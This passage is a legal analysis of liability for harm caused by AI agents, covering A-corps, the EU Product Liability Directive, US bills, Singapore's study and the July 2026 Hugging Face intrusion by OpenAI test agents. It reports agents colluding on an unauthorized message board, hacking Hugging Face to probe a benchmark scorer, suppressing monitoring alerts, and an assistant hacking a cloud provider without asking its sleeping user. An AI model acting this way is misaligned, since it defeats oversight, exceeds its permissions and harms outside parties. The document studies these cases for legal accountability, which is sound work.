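Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid torts that might deprive it of those resources. They would not need to feel fear, but they would have to notice the legal risk and weigh it correctly, and today's agents do not reliably follow even written instructions. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite, expects companies run by algorithms to be useful mostly for crime and would ban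 them.

Limited liability is the weak point for victims. Arbel and colleagues would limit owners' losses to what they had put into the A-corp, partly to encourage people to use one. Suppose a broker worth $50 million places its unmonitored agent in an A-corp with $100,000 and withdraws the profits every year. Even under strict liability, the expected damages fall to $2,000 a year, and the broker clears $118,000. A victim who loses $10 million recovers only $100,000.

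Owners would remain liable for their own negligence. Courts can also make owners pay a company's debts, known as "piercing the corporate veil", if the owners left it with too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to use this power aggressively against A-corps. A case they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows why that may be difficult. A pedestrian run down by a New York taxi sued the man behind the company that owned the cab. He had divided his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legal insurance. The court held that the company's inability to pay was not enough to make him personally liable, and left it to the legislature to raise the insurance minimum.

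Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay deters nothing if they could not practicably have prevented the harm. But the owner of an agent that no one can make safer can still decide not to run it, and in the worked example that is the right decision. Limited liability removes the owner's reason to make that decision. Customers can check an A-corp's assets and refuse to trade with it, but the rival in Case B never chose to deal with the broker's agent. Minimum capital or insurance, matched to the harm an agent could do, would solve most of the problem. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

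### Deterred innovation and careless victims

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that strict liability would impede the use of AI agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The insurers' exclusions make this a practical concern. Weil replies that if the benefits of AI exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of harm, and that liability slows AI down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits.

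The worked example supports Weil, since strict liability stopped the agent that earned $120,000 but not the one that earned $180,000. But the reply assumes that the deployer collects all the benefits. Suppose the first agent also saves the broker's customers $40,000 a year that the broker cannot charge them for. With monitoring, the agent would then be worth $10,000 a year to society, but the broker would still lose $30,000 under strict liability and would not deploy it. Negligence law would produce the better result. Such spillovers are probably small in freight and large in medical research, which is a reason not to apply one rule to every agent.

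The other classic objection to strict liability is that it weakens victims' incentive to take precautions. Suppose the rival could halve the remaining risk from a monitored agent, preventing $25,000 of expected harm a year, by spending $10,000 a year on stronger login checks. Under negligence law the rival bears the loss if the broker was careful, so it has good reason to buy the checks, whereas strict liability with full compensation removes that reason. Courts can restore some of the incentive by reducing a careless victim's damages, but only for precautions they can identify. They would probably not reduce the rival's damages for keeping more data online than it needed.

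Users may also take less care if someone else is strictly liable. If the developer paid for all the harm the freight agent did, the broker could give it every company password without bearing any of the resulting loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would make developers exclusively liable, but only for a narrow set of catastrophes, where the deployer could pay little of the damages anyway. The broker decides what the agent can access, so it should bear at least part of the loss from a spoiled load or a stolen price list.

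## Laws and bills on AI liability

Legislators have begun to decide how to divide liability for harm done by AI agents among developers, deployers and users. The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products, members of the US Congress have proposed several competing bills, and a Singapore government agency has published a study of the problem. Most of these measures focus on developers, whereas existing negligence law usually applies to deployers.

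### Defective software in the European Union

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The victim must still show that the product was defective, so the rule is less strict than the one for dynamite. The EU has had such a law since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

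A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. Another recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior. If Matthias's adaptive elevator injured a passenger, its maker could be liable under the directive even if no one was at fault.

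Developers can still avoid liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defense under certain conditions. A developer would struggle to use it for an agent that takes credentials nobody gave it, because such behavior is well known. The defense is more plausible for a new kind of failure, where victims are also least likely to be able to prove negligence.

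The directive makes several companies liable besides the one that built the agent. They include the maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside the agent, and the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer, but a deployer that only uses the agent does not.

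The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows to be likely. The defendant may rebut these presumptions. Having to show only that a fact is likely helps victims considerably in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of it.

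These rules would do much to close the proof gap, but only for some victims. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and violations of privacy do not qualify on their own. If a coding agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim from the developer, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its customers' booking records.

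The directive entered into force on December 8, 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself give a victim a claim against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the victim would depend on judges interpreting the old law in line with the directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so an agent released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. Developers update their agents constantly, so courts will probably have to decide when an old agent has changed enough to count as a new product.

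### The presumption that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does not help a victim who claims that the deployer was careless. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims prove that a breach of an existing duty caused the harm, without creating new duties for deployers or developers.

The customer in Case A would first have had to show that the broker broke a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, for example by failing to monitor the agent. The customer would also have had to show that this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's decision to cancel, and that the cancellation spoiled the load. The court would then have presumed that the lack of monitoring caused the cancellation, unless the broker showed that a monitored agent would have canceled the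 load anyway. A freight agent probably falls outside the EU's "high-risk" category, and for such systems the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal addressed a weakness of negligence law, but the customer would still have had to prove that the broker was careless. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the Parliament to agree on it, and it did so later that year. The EU has made it easier to prove a case against developers but has left claims against careless deployers to 27 national legal systems.

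### The American administration and existing law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would be more effective. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On October 9, 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

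Bessent's principle goes well beyond current law. Creators are not generally liable for what their software does, and the victim usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while the law holds nobody liable.

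The federal hacking statute, the CFAA, is hard to apply to hacks by AI agents because, as in Case B, prosecutors must prove intent. In an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not turn to the statute as it stands for such hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the company responsible for the first such incident could plead ignorance, because everyone now knows what agents can do. This is a good argument for recklessness or negligence but a weaker one for a CFAA charge, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own agent is doing so.

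Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he called the common law flexible enough for new situations and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat agents' attacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. But he did not think existing law was enough. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death, and a right for consumers to sue over an agent's cyberattack.

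Other federal proposals from 2026 differ on how much responsibility developers should bear. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would override some state AI laws but let states provide stronger protections.

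### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American bill treats AI systems as products. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, announced it in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

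The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarizes a bill that would make developers liable for a defective design, failing to warn about dangers, breaking an express promise about the product, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces these rules partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council. The claimant would have to prove the claim, but a court could infer a defect from the circumstances without proof of a specific one. This would help claimants when an agent plainly malfunctioned but nobody can find the cause in its numerical weights.

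The bill would hold a deployer liable as if it were the developer only if the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The freight broker did neither, because telling an agent to cut costs is an ordinary use. Unlike the EU directive, the bill would protect businesses as well as consumers, and it appears to count financial injury as harm. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue within four years of when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

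Under the bill, a foreign developer would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before making its system available there. According to the National Law Review, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which may be unfair to developers. That objection seems right for design choices a company made when no such liability existed, and Congress could easily resolve it by covering only later harm.

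The bill's narrow rule for deployers is harder to defend. If a broker gives a defect-free agent every company password and harm results, the broker would not be liable under the bill, because the broker neither modified nor intentionally misused the agent. Yet the broker could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else. State negligence law could cover such cases, since the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, but defendants would probably argue that they do.

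### The RISE Act's safe harbor

Haykel's "carrot" for developers is immunity from liability in return for openness, such as outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of June 2025 would apply this idea to AI that professionals use. If a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other learned professional used an AI system to serve a client, the client could not sue the developer over the system's mistakes.

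To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, how it is meant to behave and how it is known to fail, and keep them up to date. The developer would lose immunity for recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud. A professional using the model would still owe their clients the usual duty of care.

The bill sensibly assumes that a radiologist who knows a model's weaknesses can check its readings. This assumption holds less well for agents, which may file a document or order a drug before the professional has seen anything. The safe harbor would also protect a developer whose ordinary carelessness caused the error. The client could then recover only from the professional, and would receive nothing if the professional had done nothing wrong.

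### Two proposals from October 2026

In October 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill aimed at incidents like Case B. It would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. The current statute punishes reckless damage to computers, but only after an intentional break-in.

A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest account of the bill's tests for liability. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it had failed to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking. This resembles the ICC's "should have known" standard for military commanders, except that the bill does not require a guilty subordinate. After so many published incidents, the developer of a capable coding agent could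 hardly deny knowing that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

The test for operators, who correspond to deployers, is less clear. Before the bill appeared, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless deployment. According to 葉's report, the operator would have to know that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. A broker that received a report of one break-in and left the agent running would probably be guilty under Roll Call's version if the agent broke in again, but under the version in 葉's report it could still argue that it had only feared another break-in. Roll Call's broader version is better because it would punish running a dangerous system after a warning without treating the broker as if it had intended the hacking.

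Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by covering anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into computers, whether or not it is an AI agent. Imprisoning developers under a "should have known" test is a more serious concern. Murphy has warned that executives could go to jail, and few federal crimes with such penalties require only negligence.

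Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would be stricter in civil law. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The rival in Case B would benefit most, because it has no contract with anyone and cannot easily prove negligence. But a developer would bear the loss when its customer misconfigured the agent, unless the law also let the developer recover from the customer.

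None of these American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a draft. Accounts differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

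### Model bills for the states

American states can also pass their own laws, as California did with AB 316. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published model bills for state legislatures to copy. The bills have no legal force until a state adopts them.

One bill would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Like AB 316, it would stop a company from arguing that the model acted on its own. It would also give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model was defective, including its mechanisms for human control. The Future of Life Institute also wants developers, distributors and deployers to be jointly liable, so this bill would cover a careless broker too.

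The other bill covers only catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or even the absence of human control. The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI development to blasting and argues that victims cannot prove fault when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Disclosure orders and presumptions like the EU's could reduce that difficulty without removing the need to show a defect, so the case for the bill depends more on the comparison with blasting. The broker's three cases are far from catastrophic, so other law would apply to them.

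### Singapore's sleeping user

Singapore has proposed no new rule. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, reports discussions the agency convened between March and May among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The paper covers only civil liability and avoids policy recommendations. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but that victims would face serious practical difficulties.

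The group tested this on an invented case close to Case B. Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive, and then to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her payment details, but the cloud service that holds it, run by Company Z, is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. This causes more downtime for Z, and the agent accidentally publishes other people's documents, which leads to identity theft.

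Z and the people whose data leaked would have to find someone who was careless, and the group considered each party by what it controlled:

- The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, built in safeguards against illegal acts and disclosed their limits.
- The company that supplied the browser tool is a difficult defendant, because the tool correctly carried out the clicks the agent chose.
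- Company Y could have tested how often the agent disobeyed users or broke the law, and given Alice better means of control.
- Alice could have watched the agent, but constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of having one. The group suggested judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user".

The agent could have broken in even if each of them had taken reasonable care. Even if Y was careless, Singapore's courts might find its relationship with Z too distant for a duty of care, since otherwise Y would owe a duty to the whole world. Y could also argue that hacking a cloud provider was too extreme a consequence of running a booking assistant for the law to compensate.

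Some members answered that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the method. A company that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other accounts, but it should expect the agent to lose other people's money somehow. Others thought that everyone who builds or uses an agent already knows that it may behave unpredictably and accepts that risk. But if that knowledge made every harm foreseeable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and courts would in effect be imposing strict liability.

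The agent's written reasoning affects the case against Alice. In it, the agent recognized the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally have checked with her, but went ahead because she was asleep. If the record is accurate, a more careful prompt would probably have made no difference. The group warned, as others have, that such records do not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

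### When several parties contributed

Suppose the freight broker also arranges house moves and lets moving companies give instructions to its agent. A clerk at a moving company types a vague instruction. The agent misreads it because of a flaw in the model and cancels a family's storage unit. The broker has no approval step that would have caught the mistake. Rain ruins $100,000 worth of the family's belongings. A court finds the developer 50 percent responsible, the broker, as deployer, 30 percent, and the moving company, as user, 20 percent.

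Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them. If it chooses the broker, the broker can then claim $50,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the moving company. If the developer is bankrupt, the other two bear its share, typically in proportion to their own, so the broker ends up paying $60,000 and the moving company $40,000. If each party owed only its own share, the family would lose the bankrupt developer's $50,000.

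Under the EU directive, the developer would owe the family the full $100,000 for a defective agent, because other people's contributions do not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The developer could then seek repayment from the broker and the moving company under national law. If different companies had made the agent and the defective model inside it, each would owe the family the full amount. The directive would not make the broker or the moving company pay. If the manufacturers were bankrupt, the family would therefore have to prove negligence under national law, without the directive's presumptions.

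The AI LEAD Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the system, which would include the moving company. If the developer were solvent and before the court, the judge would have to dismiss the broker and the moving company, because neither had modified or intentionally misused the agent. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, either of them could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. They would have a right to repayment from the developer, but it could not or would not pay.

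This protects the family well and gives deployers a reason to choose developers with money or insurance. But it is harsh on a small broker, who for the same conduct would owe nothing if the developer were rich and $100,000 if it were bankrupt. Requiring developers to carry insurance would avoid this, since the family could then collect from the insurer.

The Future of Life Institute's product bill would let the family sue all three together and would set each company's final share by its actual contribution. Under Singapore's negligence law, the family would have to prove each party's carelessness. The IMDA group discussed a strict-liability alternative in which one company, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the victim, pays immediately and then recovers from the others according to how much each controlled. This alternative seems best for the family, because arguments about training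 data and system design could take years. The group thought it would be hard to decide which company should pay first. A deployer is easier for a stranger to identify than a model developer, but often less able to pay.

The group also considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to consumer products, to a maximum sum, or to victims close to the agent (a "one-hop" or "two-hop" limit). In Alice's case, Z would presumably be one hop away, and the people who suffered identity theft would be two hops away.

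### When a contract shifts the loss

Companies often use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. Company Y's terms state that Alice remains responsible for whatever the agent does. This term can affect what Alice may claim from Y, but it cannot take away Z's rights, because Z never agreed to it. It matters to Z mainly if Y uses it to push the cost onto a user who cannot pay. The IMDA group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the end user will bear the whole risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts some disclaimers.

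In the EU, no contract can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim under the directive, but companies remain fairly free to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that firm.

The AI LEAD Act would also make a contract term between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it waived rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm from the AI system. The Future of Life Institute says that frontier developers routinely use business contracts to pass liability to companies that can do little to test or secure the model. Its product bill would void such terms.

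This concern is sound for a broker with ten employees, who has to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the agent. It applies less to a large logistics company that negotiates a lower price in return for accepting the risk, and that may know far better than the developer where the agent will work and what could go wrong. A ban on passing liability along would prevent that bargain too, whereas the AI LEAD Act's word "unreasonably" would let a court uphold it. Either rule would protect the broker's customers as long as the contract could not reduce what they may claim.

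### The broker's cases under each regime

The EU directive is the only new liability law here that is about to take effect, and it does not help any of the broker's victims. The load in Case A is business property, the rival in Case B is a company, and a leak like the one in Case C does not destroy or corrupt data. Individuals whose data leaked may have a separate claim under data protection law. The American proposals would make the most difference in Case B, because current law gives the rival so little.

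The table assumes that a legislature adopted each bill as its sponsors describe it, that the broker did not modify the agent, and that the agent runs on a frontier model. It covers first incidents, before the broker had any warning.

| Regime | Case A: spoiled load | Case B: intrusion | Case C: leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No claim, because the load is business property | No claim, because the rival is a company | No claim for the leak alone |
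| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Would have helped link the broker's carelessness to the cancellation | Would have helped only if the broker broke a duty meant to protect the rival | Would have helped link the broker's carelessness to the leak |
| Existing US law | Broker pays if it was careless or broke its contract | Probably nobody pays | Broker may pay if it should have limited the agent's access |
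| AI LEAD Act | Developer pays if the agent was defective, or the broker in its place if the developer is insolvent or out of reach | Developer pays if unsafe design led to the break-in, with the broker again as substitute | Developer pays if the agent was too easy to trick, with the broker again as substitute |
| RISE Act | No effect, because a freight broker is probably not a learned professional | No effect | No effect |
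| AI Agent Accountability Act | Does not apply, because nobody hacked anything | Developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards; broker liable only if it was at least reckless | Probably does not apply, because the agent used access it already had |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developer probably pays, even if it was careful | Developer probably pays, even if it was careful | Developer may pay, unless the outsider's trick breaks the causal link |
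| Trump America AI Act (draft) | Developer or broker pays if it failed to prevent foreseeable harm | Same test, with foreseeability in dispute | Broker probably pays, because such tricks are a known danger |
| Model product liability bill | Developer pays if the model was defective, and the broker may share the cost | Doubtful, because state product liability law rarely covers purely financial loss | Doubtful unless the leak caused injury or property damage |
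| Model strict liability bill | Does not apply, because the harm is not catastrophic | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Singapore's current law | Broker pays if it was careless or broke its contract | Claim may fail because the rival is too remote from the broker | Broker may pay if it gave the agent unsafe access |

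## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Under existing American law, the rival in Case B would probably recover nothing. Something similar happened to a real company in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hilbert's example of a cybersecurity agent appears to come from this incident. In November, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion.

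### The test and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using the benchmark ExploitGym, which gives an agent software with a known flaw and scores whether the agent can exploit it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and closed off the test environment from the internet except for one link through another company's software.

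The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unauthorized message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

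Many of these agents were assigned to exploit flaws that turned out not to be exploitable, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around. The agents also recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

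METR's figures are approximate. Its data did not capture all of the activity, and to read the transcripts its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, while Cohen and colleagues describe roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed the attack well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had learned of it.

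The known harm was modest. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the data the agents reportedly took, answers to a hacking benchmark, as fairly benign. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not sue for now but called for changes to the law.

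### California's complaint

State officials took up the matter instead. By mid-August, according to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company on August 24. California opened an investigation in September, and on November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil lawsuit in San Francisco.

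The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm or endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. Neither requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, which is probably why the state chose them.

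California's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, but deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public products. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

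California blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances of strict control over such tests were misleading.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number suggests a pattern, but it does not show how many tests OpenAI ran or how many of these incidents affected outsiders. Some did. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several that OpenAI has acknowledged since July, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

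California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. None of this would compensate Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once, which would hardly matter to OpenAI, but the penalty could be enormous if every misled customer counted.

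OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the Attorney General's office. California, however, alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the incidents.

OpenAI could defend itself by arguing that every laboratory has this problem, since common practice is some evidence of what reasonable care requires. But a claimant could use the same argument to show that the problem was well known and that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

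OpenAI's later changes may be a better answer to the demand for a court order, since such an order is mainly useful against a continuing danger. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes an August statement in which the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. California can reply by pointing to OpenAI's October disclosure, reported by Boone, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

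No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case goes to trial, calling its agents "rogue" is unlikely to help OpenAI. California describes that idea as science fiction, and Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong remedies. AB 316 would probably also bar OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense.

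### Why hacking law may reach nobody

The CFAA, the federal hacking statute, is the obvious basis for a criminal charge, but it requires intentional access. The agents tried to get into Hugging Face's systems, but they are not persons and cannot be guilty of a crime. OpenAI is a legal person, but nobody there is known to have intended the break-in or even been aware of it at the time. The software developer Voss (2026) concludes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that there is nobody to charge.

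eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil as writing that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for the catastrophic risks they create.

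Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecution is plausible under the part of the CFAA that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could be reckless.

The weakness of this theory is that the access must be intentional, as Voss points out, although recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, so he intended the access even if he did not intend the damage. OpenAI's staff did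 not start the test in order to enter anyone else's systems.

A prosecutor might also treat the agents as OpenAI's instruments, just as the law treats a dog's attack as its owner's if he ordered it. That comparison depends on the owner's intent, which is missing here. Ryan Calo told AFP that a criminal case would probably fail because the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. That test is stricter than ordinary recklessness, which requires only consciously ignoring a serious risk. Even if OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes, it probably was not certain that its agents would attack another company.

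In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, but the order cannot remove the requirement to prove intent. Hugging Face would also have to prove intent if it sued under the CFAA, because the statute compensates only losses caused by a violation.

British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that Parliament may need to decide whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause cyber harm. In the United States, the Hawley–Murphy bill would do much the same for developers whose agents hack.

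### Negligence

Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent, and the evidence of carelessness is fairly strong. Voss points to a May 2026 paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, that introduced ExploitGym. In its tests, GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks, but 90 of the solutions did not count because the model had exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's normal safety filters, once switched back on, blocked every attempted exploit. OpenAI therefore had reason to know, two months before the attack, that its agents strayed from their assignments and that its filters could stop them.

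OpenAI's best defense is that it had to switch the filters off to test the agents' hacking ability. Some commentators compare this to a crash test, for which engineers may need to remove a car's brakes. The need to test is a good reason to remove the safeguards, but engineers run crash tests on a closed track, so a court would look mainly at how well OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents. The link to the outside may have seemed reasonable at the time, but failing to notice for days that hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards were attacking another company is much harder to justify.

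OpenAI could also argue that nothing like this had happened before. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of its board, argues in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that an attack of this sort was bound to come. Under *Hughes*, a court would ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and unauthorized access is a foreseeable result of testing agents that hack. Calo expects the lack of precedent to help OpenAI but not later defendants. Anthropic disclosed within days that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests, so any laboratory that runs such a test now has clear warning.

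The claim could still fail because of the type of loss. Hugging Face spent money on repairs and investigators, and nobody was injured. If a court classed the cost as purely financial, Hugging Face would probably recover nothing, because it had no special relationship with OpenAI. Hugging Face's best reply would be that the agents damaged its servers, which are its property. Apart from this problem, it would be an unusually well-placed plaintiff. According to Voss, Weil observes that OpenAI identified itself, publicly described how it had weakened the safeguards, and can easily afford to pay.

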